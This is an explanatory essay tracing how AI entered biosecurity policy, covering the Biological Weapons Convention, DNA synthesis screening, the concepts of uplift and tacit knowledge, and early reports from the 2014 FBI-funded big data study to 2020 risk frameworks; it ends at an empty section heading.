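# How AI became a biosecurity policy issue: from the first mentions to steady attention

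## What was biosecurity policy before AI, and what did AI add?

Biosecurity is the set of measures that governments, laboratories and companies take to prevent the deliberate misuse, theft or release of dangerous biological agents and knowledge. Biosecurity policy existed for decades before artificial intelligence (AI) began to receive passing mentions in the early 2010s. Since then, and especially since 2023, officials, researchers and AI companies have argued that AI systems could make biological harm easier to cause or more severe. The older policy included a treaty that bound states, laws on who may hold dangerous microbes, some oversight of risky research, and voluntary checks on orders of synthetic DNA. It included very little to stop a person from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, partly because scientists and officials had decided that open science was worth more than the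 protection of secrecy.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Members of the BWC also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 189 member states and describes their duties. They must destroy any such weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, refuse to help anyone else get them, and take whatever national measures are needed to enforce the ban at home. Because the treaty binds only states, it reaches private persons through these national measures. Members also agree to share equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology as fully as possible, which includes much of the science behind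 the weapons.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the convention has no inspectorate. Members tried to add one. Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that negotiators worked from 1995 on a legally binding protocol with on-site visits, which the United States rejected on 25 July 2001. The head of the American delegation, Ambassador Donald Mahley, argued that visits would put commercial secrets and biodefence work at risk. He also argued that they would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site, since a state could hide a weapons effort in facilities it had no duty to declare. His argument has some merit, because much of the equipment for legitimate biology would also serve a weapons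 programme, so finding it would prove little. But other governments knew of this difficulty and still wanted the protocol. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that no other country present opposed it.

Members hold a review conference every five years. The next one opened that November, while the anthrax letters were frightening the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. It was suspended on its last day. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the United States had caused an uproar by proposing to end the negotiating process.

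The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still provides no way to verify compliance and has no permanent body to assess new science, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a treaty working group on 7 December 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The lack of a scientific body made it harder to deal with AI when it came up at treaty meetings. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among seven subjects on which the group owes recommendations to the 2027 review conference. The group had five negotiating days left when the article appeared in September. The treaty also has little money. Its annual budget is about US$2 million, based on an estimate by CBW Events, which publishes reports from the meetings, that US$600,000 is roughly 30 per cent of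 it.

### From guarding microbes to overseeing research

The anthrax letters changed policy more in Washington than in Geneva. The Justice Department counted five people killed and 17 sickened, and its investigation concluded that the late microbiologist Dr Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Long before the case closed, officials said the sender was probably an American scientist. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says these statements created a crisis for science, in which the public began to see researchers as a possible source of the danger as well as a defence against it.

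Congress first tightened control of materials, specifically the listed pathogens and toxins that American law calls select agents. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories holding them to register, barred some people from handling them, and set rules for physical security. Knowledge was harder to control, and a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink took up that problem in 2002. Its 2004 report, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. The report centers on the "dual use" dilemma, which arises when research or technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A study of how a disease overcomes immunity, for example, can help both a vaccine maker and someone who wants the vaccine to fail.

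The committee found that no body had the authority to weigh those two sides before an experiment began. It proposed a review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", broadly those that would defeat a vaccine, make an infection resist treatment, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, widen the range of hosts it infects, let it evade diagnosis or detection, or make it usable as a weapon. Local biosafety committees, about 400 of which already reviewed genetic engineering, would review these proposals first and pass the difficult ones to a national committee.

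The National Academies committee was less strict about publication, and wanted scientists and journals to police themselves. It endorsed the principle, American policy since 1985, that the results of fundamental research should stay as unrestricted as possible and that formal classification should be the only means of control. It also rejected a vaguer category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, arguing that discouraging defensive research would do more damage than the occasional dangerous paper. This part of the report matters most for the later argument about AI, because the knowledge stayed public and AI developers could train on it two decades later.

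The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, much as the committee had urged. The board's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the committee's report was "not the only stimulus", since the administration had already begun its own review. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), written for Congress, describes a board with up to 25 voting members from biology, law and security, and twelve duties. The board gives advice but does not approve experiments. In 2005, in its first known consultation on an unpublished result, it considered a paper that described the reconstruction of a past pandemic virus. The members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk, and asked only that the journal print an editorial on biosecurity beside the paper.

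Synthetic DNA opened a different gap, because rules on stored pathogens work by controlling samples, and a company that builds DNA to a customer's specification needs no sample. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) therefore recommended synthesis screening, in which providers check who is ordering and what the ordered sequence is, follow up on anything that raises concern, and contact the authorities if the concern remains. Compliance was voluntary. HHS revised the guidance in October 2023, after a review that had begun in 2020 (HHS, 2023).

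The US government introduced firmer rules as a condition of research funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, reports that on 5 November 2026 the government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from officially approved suppliers that screen. The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days. It doesn't cover researchers without federal money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to include them. Most federal oversight of biological research has the same gap. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) found that, of the main federal mechanisms, only the select agent programme applied regardless of who funds the work.

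### Two routes from AI to biological risk

Worries about AI and biology usually concern one of two kinds of system. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, are trained on text, and answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, and predict or design molecules, proteins or genetic sequences. The researcher Jonas Sandbrink popularised this division in 2023. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), still covers general-purpose models and biological AI tools in separate parts of its chapter on prevention.

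LLMs could increase the number of people able to cause biological harm, because someone with bad intentions and no training might get explanations, plans and advice that would otherwise take years of study or a willing expert. With biological design tools, the concern is that an expert might make something worse than experts could make before. The two risks call for different remedies. A company that runs a chatbot can refuse certain questions and watch for suspicious users, but many design tools are research software for specialists, and the functions that make them useful in medicine are often the ones that cause concern. The risks can also combine if a language model learns to operate a design tool for a user who could not.

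Batalis divides the path to a biological agent into a planning phase and a physical phase. Chatbots and design tools both apply mainly to the planning phase, since neither handles materials. Much of what a chatbot offers was already in textbooks, papers and videos, though a beginner may find the chatbot far easier to use.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) gives a more exact way to state the question. It treats risk as a list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *c*), each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. It pairs each scenario with a version in which the actor also has AI, with probability *p′* and consequence *c′*. AI raises the risk if *p′* is greater than *p*, or *c′* is greater than *c*, provided the other value does not fall by more. In these terms, the LLM argument is mostly about probability, and the ceiling argument about consequence.

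The paper accepts the direction of the first claim but not its size, because nobody had the data to say how much *p* moves. It is more doubtful about the second, arguing that conventional engineering could in principle reach anything an AI tool designs after enough rounds of trial and error. Until someone shows otherwise, it argues, an analyst should hold *c* fixed and count the rounds that AI saves. That saving was hard to measure. In one ordinary laboratory engineering project, a machine-learning method beat the conventional one nearly 29-fold, but the team had spent more than a year developing it, and the approach that did best on one task did worst on a second. The paper's argument is a useful check on loose talk about "superhuman" pathogens, but it is less useful as reassurance. A design that would take more rounds than any laboratory could carry out is out of reach in practice, so a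 tool that brings it within reach has raised the ceiling.

### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Most of the dispute about LLMs concerns two further ideas. The first is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not convey. A bread recipe gives the quantities, oven temperature and time, but a beginner will not learn from it how dough feels after enough kneading or why a loaf came out flat. Someone who works beside a baker for a month picks these things up, often without the baker explaining them.

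Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. For example, a study of uplift in baking could give one group of beginners cookbooks and a web connection, give a second group the same plus an AI assistant, and compare their bread. Without the first group, a decent loaf from the second wouldn't show that the AI helped, because the web might have been enough. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) frames the same comparison in terms of "marginal risk", the risk an AI system adds beyond that of existing tools. If the judges marked written baking plans instead of loaves, they would learn about the beginners' access to information but hardly anything about their skill.

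To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose a beginner has a 90 per cent chance of finding a good recipe and a 10 per cent chance of turning it into good bread. The overall chance of success is 9 per cent. An assistant that guarantees a good recipe raises this to 10 per cent. An assistant that instead coaches the beginner through the kneading, so that a good recipe becomes good bread 50 per cent of the time, raises it to 45 per cent.

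Biosecurity had long relied on that second figure being low. Non-state groups have tried biological attacks before with limited success, and *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes this to the difficulty of the work. No law created that barrier and no agency maintains it. For the same reason, CNAS was particularly concerned about AI systems' emerging ability to help a user work out why an experiment had failed, which is closer to hands-on guidance than to written instructions. Much of the later testing was meant to find out whether AI weakens tacit knowledge as a barrier, which would remove a protection that older policy took for granted, or only makes written instructions easier to find, which would add rather little.

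### Four levels of attention

It is easy to show that people began to talk more about AI and biology, but harder to show that governments began to take the subject seriously. It helps to distinguish four levels of attention: a passing mention, a dedicated report, a standing programme with staff and money, and an official rule.

On 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, warned of "AI-formulated bio-weapons" in a London speech about the future of AI in general. This was a clear example of a passing mention, and it committed no one to anything. Other writers have since quoted the phrase, however, and each quotation adds to a count of mentions.

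CNAS's August 2024 report is an example of the second level. In it, CNAS repeats the warning from Harris and similar ones from Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. CNAS then examines whether these warnings are true and concludes that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. A keyword search would wrongly count the report as alarm. It would also misclassify the work of Peppin and colleagues, who mention AI and biological risk on nearly every page to argue that, for the systems available in 2024, the evidence did not support the popular concern.

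For the third level, the NSABB is a good comparison from before the AI period. It had a charter, members, a support office, and running costs of about $976,000 a year, according to the estimate in CIDRAP's *HHS sets up board to combat misuse of biotech research*. The nearest equivalents for AI are the institutes that the British and American governments set up to test advanced models, including for biological risk. Their testing continues in months when ministers give no speeches, so a count of mentions will tend to understate their work.

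An official rule may hardly appear in such a count. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework under which, as Batalis explains, companies supplying synthetic DNA to federally funded projects had to attest that they screened their orders. The screening is the same whether or not the customer used AI to plan the work, so a researcher looking for warnings about AI could easily overlook the requirement. Yet it had a greater effect than the speech in London on what laboratories and suppliers had to do.

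## When did AI first appear in biosecurity policy papers?

The best candidate for AI's first appearance is a 2014 report funded by the FBI. Its subject was "big data", and its published summary mentions "artificial intelligence" only once, in a diagram. From about 2011 to 2016, people who worried that computers might help someone design a biological weapon tended to write about big data, bioinformatics or "enabling technologies", so a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss much of this discussion. A search for any mention of computing in biology would also bring in a great deal about stolen hospital records and trade secrets, which has little to do with weapons.

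### Computing in the treaty's science papers

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) review new science around their review conferences, and the December 2011 conference prompted several surveys. One came from a workshop in Beijing in late 2010, which the National Academies describe as an independent contribution from the international scientific community. Hart and Trapp wrote another, a synthesis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that includes a section on "Systems biology and bio-informatics". Bioinformatics uses computers to store, compare and analyse biological data such as gene sequences. Systems biology models how the parts of an organism work together, and relies heavily on computation. In its submission to the conference (United Nations, 2011), China also listed systems biology among the fast-moving fields, along with synthetic biology and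 genomics.

The following year, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small secretariat, produced a background paper titled *Advances in enabling technologies* (2012). By 2014, according to CBW Events, the members' annual meeting of experts had moved on to pathogenicity, virulence, toxicology and immunology. The working papers UNODA lists for that meeting include an American one on pathogenicity and virulence and a British one on how pathogens evade the immune response. The science agenda that year was about how microbes cause disease, and software that might help someone work this out was at most a side issue.

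These papers are weak evidence that AI had become a policy issue. Machine learning was already common in bioinformatics, but much of the field is ordinary databases and statistics, and a heading about bioinformatics doesn't show whether anyone had considered that software could change who is able to cause harm. The technical reviews for the treaty may well contain an earlier use of the words "artificial intelligence", but it would count as a passing mention, the lowest of the four levels of attention.

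### Why the FBI was involved

The FBI set up its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate after the attacks of September 2001. The directorate's Biological Countermeasures Unit spent much of its effort on outreach to biologists. According to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), contentious dealings had deepened scientists' distrust of law enforcement. Universities were also facing new security requirements at the time. The FBI hired AAAS to host a series of meetings between researchers and security officials, in collaboration with the Association of American Universities. An AAAS report on personnel security (2012) has a section on the FBI's outreach and the dual-use dilemma.

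Select agent laws gave the government no way to see what someone did with published data on a laptop, so the FBI depended on scientists to notice trouble and report it. Its outreach also reached researchers who were unlikely to read security reports. Kozminski (2015) interviewed an FBI special agent for *Biosecurity in the age of Big Data*, published in *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, a journal for cell biologists.

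The big data project grew out of this relationship. Georgia Tech (2014) announced in January that Margaret Kosal, a security scholar on its faculty, would take part in a year-long study by AAAS and the countermeasures unit. According to Georgia Tech, the organisers held a public forum that April and webcast it live. The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), which advises countries on crime prevention and criminal justice, joined as a partner.

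The result was AAAS's *National and Transnational Security Implications of Big Data in the Life Sciences* (2014). A contract from the countermeasures unit supported the work, and Edward You, a supervisory special agent in the unit, co-chaired the working group with Kavita Berger of AAAS. Seven of the 19 members came from companies, including Microsoft Research, Intel, Amazon Web Services and Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. The others included academic computer scientists and biologists, a retired appeals court judge and a UNICRI official. Five outside experts advised the group, and their fields included amateur biology and philosophy (UNICRI, 2014).

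This was a better mix than some later assessments of AI and biology had. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, a 2024 article, criticizes such frameworks for not always drawing on real experts in computer science or biological data. The FBI paid for the study and supplied a chairman, but it did not adopt the findings as policy. A disclaimer in the 2014 report states that its concerns and suggestions reflect discussions at the project's workshop and are not necessarily the views of the directorate.

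### Two different worries about data

The working group defined big data by its volume, variety, speed of change and unreliability. A typical project might combine hospital records, gene sequences and social media posts, in different formats and all containing errors. The group then listed technologies for analysing such data, and noted that analysts often combined several of them. Machine learning has its own entry, described only as "Learn from input data", alongside natural language processing, image and speech recognition and several statistical methods. Artificial intelligence appears under data mining, as one of the fields that data mining draws on. The list does not single out AI as a special danger.

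AAAS identified two main security risks. One was that someone could break into the data or corrupt it. The other was that someone could analyse data from several sources to design a pathogen, toxin or other biologically active molecule that would harm chosen targets or get past existing defences. Only the design risk is a direct precursor of the present debate about AI.

The group illustrated the risks with three hypothetical scenarios, which UNICRI outlined in November 2014. In one, a state designs, but does not necessarily make, an agent aimed at part of its own population. In another, a non-state actor uses computational analysis to find what distinguishes dangerous strains of a microbe from harmless ones. In the third, a group outside the United States tries to keep health officials from discovering its covert work.

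The threat of corrupted data was easier to imagine. UNICRI's announcement opens with HealthMap, a website that gathers reports of disease from news and social media. In March 2014 it shared a local news report of eight deaths in Guinea, nine days before the World Health Organization reported the start of a major outbreak there. Such a system is also a target. Tanya Berger-Wolf, a computer scientist in the working group, told Medill on the Hill, a student news service, in 2016 that a flood of false messages would hide the accurate ones and delay the response to a new outbreak. The news service called this a more immediate threat than weapon design. That seems right for the time, since hackers already knew how to flood a system with junk, while using data analysis to design a weapon remained hypothetical.

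### The decision tree

AAAS offered a decision tree for judging such risks. An analyst answers a series of questions to reach one of three qualitative results: no risk, an unlikely risk or a plausible risk.

A small group without state backing might want to design something harmful by running analysis software on published data. The analyst first asks whether the group has the motivation, access, technical capability and intent. If it lacks any of these, there is no attack and no risk. For a group that has all four, the tree has separate branches for exploiting weaknesses in databases or software and for using the technology to design a harmful agent. This group belongs on the design branch because it doesn't need to break into anything.

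The analyst now asks how much skill the design would take. If it takes a great deal, the tree points to a state or a well-resourced group. If it takes little, individuals and small groups become possible too. The analyst then asks whether existing countermeasures would be sufficient and whether the consequences would be severe. The risk is plausible if countermeasures are weak and consequences are severe, and unlikely if a good countermeasure is already in place.

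If better software became available and nothing else in the case changed, only the answer about skill would be different, but that would be enough to make the small group a possible attacker. Much of the later argument about large language models is about this same question of skill, which the working group had already identified in 2014, when it had no chatbots to consider.

Technical capability appears twice in the tree, as something the adversary already has and as the skill the task requires, so two analysts could easily count it differently. "Plausible" is also so broad that it could cover both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten-thousand chance, which would call for quite different amounts of money and effort. The triplets in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* at least allow for that difference. The tree's main weakness is that it doesn't show how much skill a design takes.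 Analysts have to determine that separately, and in 2014 the working group relied on expert opinion.

Its main strength is that it makes the analyst consider the adversary. AAAS noted that scientists' own assessments often left out an adversary's capabilities and access to materials and facilities. That omission is serious because an adversary would still need these to turn a computer design into a weapon.

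The group paired the tree with a second set of questions about benefits, which covered whether big data would help with a real national or social problem, whether it would improve on current methods, and whether it might infringe human rights. AAAS knew of no other group that had tried to weigh the risks and benefits of a specific technology together. Two years later, Berger told Medill on the Hill that acting early might head off a risk, but might also mean misjudging the risk or blocking a useful application before anyone had developed it.

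### A gap in the law

In the report, AAAS found that "no adequate legal or technical solutions exist" to stop adversaries from using data and analytic technologies to design biological weapons. It defined design narrowly, as creating a blueprint for eventual development.

The working group listed the BWC, American law and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. These existing bans deter people and let the authorities punish those they catch, but they do not stop a person from analysing public data in private. At that stage there may be no theft, sample or suspicious purchase to detect. The group therefore relied on the policies of institutions and the conduct of individuals, as the Fink report had done on the question of publication ten years earlier.

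The finding described the law accurately, but it was not evidence that anyone could design a weapon this way. The group did not test whether the software of the day would have helped, and it proposed no new controls. Its four recommendations were that the US government regularly assess the risks and benefits with scientists, help develop teaching materials, work through possible solutions in detail, and review whether existing law was adequate. Only the last might have led to new legislation. These were modest requests from a group that had just found no adequate safeguard, though they fit Berger's worry about acting on a poor estimate of the risk.

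### The workshops turn to theft

The FBI's next large effort focused more on data theft. At the FBI's request, the National Academies held a workshop on the "bioeconomy", Washington's favoured new term for the field, meaning economic activity based on biological research. *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2015), an informal recap by Academies staff, records what participants discussed and does not present the Academies' conclusions.

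The July 2015 discussion was mostly about espionage. Large breaches at the US government's personnel office and the health insurer Anthem had recently made news, and the FBI had seen a 53 per cent rise in economic espionage cases in a year. The keynote speaker described a scheme to take seeds from test fields in Iowa and send them abroad. Participants discussed encryption, access controls and the duties of company boards.

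Weapons were a smaller part of the programme. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, reminded participants that synthetic biology had made physical samples unnecessary. She also warned that thieves might steal defensive research and misuse it. Data theft could therefore add to the risk of weapons by helping someone design them. Kosal made a similar point to Medill on the Hill, adding that most big data in the life sciences was on private computers and servers, outside the government's control.

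In other cases the two worries need different remedies. Encryption protects a company's seed data from a rival, but it does not stop someone from designing something harmful using papers that anyone can download. Making more data secret might slow that person down, but it would also hinder open science.

The third workshop, in October 2016, concentrated on medical records and the privacy, ownership and security of health data. The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy III* (2016), another informal recap, mentions that the company Synthetic Genomics used machine learning and text mining in a software platform to organise data for researchers. The speaker, Todd Peterson, expected the platform, combined with cheaper DNA synthesis, to greatly speed up the cycle of designing, building and testing organisms. He presented this as progress and said his company belonged to a consortium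 that screened customers and DNA orders. Another speaker, Howard Federoff, said that faster engineering of organisms raised familiar biosecurity concerns. Together, these talks contained the pieces of the later argument about AI and biosecurity. Writers later called the overlap between computer security and biosecurity "cyberbiosecurity".

### AI by name at the United Nations

Meanwhile, on 7 October 2015, UNICRI and Georgia's mission to the UN held a meeting in New York on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, with "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence" in its title. About 130 people from more than 65 countries attended, according to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015). Much of the meeting was about national action plans, which set out a country's priorities for reducing CBRN risks. Georgia was the first country to adopt one with UNICRI's support and wanted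 to share its experience.

The programme also included a briefing on AI and autonomous robots. UNICRI said it was concerned that terrorists might want to use autonomous systems to deliver dangerous materials. This argument differs from the one in the 2014 report. Carrying a harmful substance does not require biological knowledge, so the concern does not involve chatbots or biological design tools. It is much the same whether the substance is chemical, biological or radiological.

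The UNICRI event has the better claim to being first if the test is a meeting that named AI alongside biological weapons. But the substance of the later concern seems a more useful test, and the 2014 report meets it better because it examined whether software that learns from data could help someone design a weapon. The report was devoted to big data, however, and mentioned AI only in passing.

Two standing programmes also existed by 2015, but neither focused on AI and biology together. The FBI's outreach programme had staff and money and dealt with biosecurity in general. UNICRI had a new programme on AI and robotics, and it lists a course on the subject for media professionals among its activities for the following March. Neither body had the power to write rules for laboratories or software companies.

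## What did the first reports on AI and biology argue?

Between 2017 and 2021, a small number of researchers and institutes published the first works that treated AI and biology together as a security problem. Most of them wrote about "convergence", the growing overlap of biology with other technologies such as AI, robotics and 3D printing. *Bio Plus X*, a SIPRI report by Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019), found no agreed definition of the word and used it for a spectrum on which technologies move closer together to different degrees and may never merge. AI was rarely the main subject. It usually got a section or a few paragraphs alongside cheaper DNA synthesis, laboratory robots and 3D printers, and researchers mostly expected the risks to come from combining these technologies.

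### Laboratories that need less skill

Eleonore Pauwels, a researcher at the Wilson Center in Washington, wrote or contributed to much of this early work. In *The Intelligent and Connected Bio-Labs of the Future* (September 2017), Dunlap and Pauwels described laboratories where machines would take over much of the work of trained biologists. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules, would analyse genetic sequences and help plan changes to an organism. Robots would do the physical work, sometimes in "cloud labs", commercial laboratories that customers instruct over the internet. Dunlap and Pauwels expected such machines to need "less tacit knowledge for use and analysis", which would open genetic engineering to people with little or no formal training.

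This worry differs from the later one about chatbots, because the machine does the work and the person doesn't learn how to do it. In the earlier baking example, a beginner could get a decent loaf from a bread machine as well as from a teacher's instructions. Either kind of help could therefore weaken the protection that tacit knowledge had given biosecurity.

The evidence in the brief was thin. Dunlap and Pauwels reported that synthetic biology companies had raised over $1 billion in 2016 and AI companies more than $5 billion. These figures show where investors expected growth, but they are little help in judging whether an untrained person could do anything dangerous. The brief also conceded that the hardest step still took technical know-how. It predicted that this would change, but didn't offer a way to tell when it had.

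Dunlap and Pauwels made a stronger case about policy. In 2016 the American intelligence agencies and the president's science advisers had both warned that someone might misuse gene editing. Dunlap and Pauwels complained that neither warning considered how AI and automation might increase the danger or make it arrive sooner. Members of the BWC had discussed automation and bioengineering at their review conferences without producing new guidance. The brief also presented AI as one of the best available defences, since software might learn to recognise signs of engineering in an unknown sample. Only a few laboratories were working on this, with little money.

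The World Economic Forum's *Intelligent and connected bio-labs* (2017) brought the argument to a wider audience in October. In *How to Optimize Human Biology* (2017), published the same month, Johnson and Pauwels asked what ethical, legal and social questions would arise if doctors combined AI with gene editing.

Pauwels then wrote *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* for United Nations University, which published it in January 2019. The report recommended a "foresight capacity" within the UN, in effect an observatory that would monitor new technologies and assess their possible consequences. The BWC had no permanent body to do this for biology, so the proposal addressed a gap. But the report covered AI's implications for the UN's whole prevention agenda, which is much wider than biological weapons.

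### Expertise stored in files and machines

AI had a smaller part in the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). Its main product was a framework for judging how much a new biological capability should worry defence planners. The criteria are how easy the technology is to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm. The National Academies' later *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) describes the approach as integrating assessments of the actor and of the technology.

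The 2018 National Academies study discusses AI when it considers weapons that would harm only certain people, chosen by their genes or medical history. Experts had feared such weapons for decades but had also thought them implausible. According to Brockmann and colleagues, the study judged that they might become more feasible because health and genetic data had become widely available and AI had become better at analysing them. The study also suggested that few would try to build them, since the work would take a lot of money, expertise and technical support and would probably need a well-resourced and determined actor.

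Natasha Bajema, a researcher at the US military's National Defense University, gave the most careful account of tacit knowledge in these years. *WMD in the Digital Age* (Bajema, 2018) covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. She named 3D printing, advanced robotics, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as the technologies that were changing the threat. She did not list AI among them, and discussed it mainly as a way to analyse very large data sets and to let drones fly and pick targets with less human control.

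Bajema's central idea was that digital technology can store expertise, so that an expert does the hard part once and other people can reuse it. In one of her examples, staff at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, scanned a waste container in 2014, designed a lid for it on a computer and 3D-printed the lid. Designing the lid took skill, but someone without that skill can load the file into a suitable printer and produce the same part. Bajema saw the same thing in laboratory machines that run a programmed procedure and in videos of experiments. One scientific journal had already published more than 8,000 such videos.

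She didn't claim that this made expertise unnecessary. Some hands-on skills, she wrote, will always take demonstration and repetition, and standard genetic parts can behave unpredictably inside a living cell. She quoted the geneticist Craig Venter, whose team of highly experienced biologists needed a long process of trial and error to make a synthetic bacterium in 2010. She also acknowledged that there were so far few direct links between the new technologies and weapons of mass destruction. Her paper is therefore a forecast, but it is more specific than the Wilson Center brief because it identifies where the skill would go.

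Bajema argued that controls on possession, the basis of the select agent laws, would work badly for 3D printers and gene-editing kits. A government that finds an unauthorised group with weapons-grade nuclear material has a fair idea of what the group wants, but it cannot infer intent from ownership of a printer or kit, because nearly everyone who owns one has an ordinary use for it.

### Three risks from AI, and the reasons to doubt them

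SIPRI published *Bio Plus X*, by Brockmann and colleagues, in March 2019 with funding from the German foreign ministry. They drew on interviews with officials and technical experts, a session at a Stockholm security conference the previous September, and three background papers, one of them by Pauwels. They examined 3D printing, AI and robotics, setting out each technology's possible benefits, the ways someone might use it for a biological weapon, and the obstacles.

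The reports mostly discuss machine learning, and they start with its limits. A system needs large amounts of representative data. It works reliably only on the task it was built for, and may fail in ways that no person would. Its answers are also hard to explain. These limits affect defenders as much as attackers. For example, AI might help investigators decide whether an outbreak was deliberate, but the arms control consultant Ralf Trapp told SIPRI that bodies such as the UN Security Council might not accept a finding that nobody could explain.

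The report then considers whether someone could use AI to study genetic and health data and design a weapon that harmed only a particular person or group. Brockmann and colleagues took both this idea and the objection about money and expertise from the National Academies. They added that most people who want to hurt a particular person or group have far simpler means, and concluded that such weapons might not be an urgent or major risk. The argument about simpler means is persuasive for criminals and terrorists, but less so for a state that wanted to attack unnoticed. A state is also most likely to have the money.

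Brockmann and colleagues also accepted that AI could, "at least theoretically", make it easier to develop an advanced agent by helping someone find changes that would make a microbe more harmful or help it spread. Their doubts were about the steps after design. A person would still need a laboratory, although they noted that cloud labs might complicate this. Turning a design into a working virus, and then producing it in quantity, takes expertise that most terrorist groups lack and would struggle to find. The objection about expertise matters most for the later debate. It assumes that expertise stays scarce, which was reasonable in 2019, but the report offered no way to check whether this was still true.

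The remaining risk was the exposure of biological data. Thieves could target companies that store genetic and health records or use AI to process them, and the cloud storage that some of these companies use might be easier to attack. Criminals might use the stolen data for fraud, extortion or industrial espionage, and bioterrorists might use it to design targeted weapons. The report called such weapons hypothetical. Anyone who finds them implausible has no reason to think stolen data adds much to the weapons risk, though the theft could still be serious for patients.

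Brockmann and colleagues warned against exaggerating the effect of AI, robotics and 3D printing, because most actors still lacked the expertise to exploit them. They were more worried about the institutions. Existing rules covered the three technologies only partly and often indirectly, and the bodies that administered those rules were much less connected to one another than the technologies were.

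The report's best-known proposal was a scientific advisory board for the BWC, to give members regular advice on new science. They have still not created one. SIPRI also wanted governments to assess new technologies more systematically, and universities to require courses in ethics, law and biosafety for all natural science students. It asked the private sector to strengthen its own standards, but the report's summary of recommendations doesn't single out AI developers.

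These works are not independent confirmations of one another. *Bio Plus X* cites Dunlap and Pauwels for the claim that machine learning could help make a microbe more dangerous, draws most of its doubts from the National Academies, and cites Bajema on convergence and on how 3D printing might help conceal a weapons programme. A small circle of authors was reading the same few sources and reasoning about what might happen. Their agreement shows that the argument seemed sensible to specialists, but it adds little evidence about how much AI would help anyone.

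### A method for judging the risk

The earlier authors had described particular dangers and given an opinion on each. In *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, a 2020 article in the journal Health Security, John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson asked how an analyst should form such opinions. They argued that a specialist who looks at only one of the two fields is unlikely to understand the risks where they meet, and that the uncertainties multiply as technologies merge.

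They first worked out what criteria an assessment of AI and biotechnology together would have to meet. They then compared the strengths and limitations of three risk frameworks published by others and applied them to examples of AI in biotechnology. None was adequate alone, so they proposed a hybrid. One of its parameters is democratisation, meaning here how far a capability spreads beyond the specialists who first had it.

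A hypothetical case shows why an older framework, the four questions in the National Academies' 2018 study, might work poorly. An analyst uses it to assess a free program that suggests changes to proteins. The program is easy to use, but it makes nothing physical, so how well the result would work as a weapon depends on later laboratory work. An attacker would need a laboratory and the training to use it. Defenders could probably limit the harm from most of the resulting proteins. The analyst would reasonably record a modest level of concern.

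If a different company then releases a system that guides beginners through laboratory work, an attacker needs less training to use the protein program. The old assessment of the program is out of date, even though the program has not changed. An analyst who reviews technologies one at a time, and only when they change, will miss this. An analyst using the decision tree in the 2014 big data report would notice the added risk, but the tree is too coarse to show how much the risk has grown. Democratisation is a useful addition because it leads analysts to consider who can use a capability, whichever technology widened access.

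The hybrid framework could help by making experts state their assumptions and apply them consistently, but its results would still depend on their estimates. In 2020 nobody had measured how much AI helped a person with biological work, so two analysts with different guesses would fill in the framework differently. Nelson returned to the problem at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Report launch*, by Nelson and Rose, warned that without a calibrated understanding people might either overstate the threats from AI and biology or fail to recognise them.

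### Cyberbiosecurity

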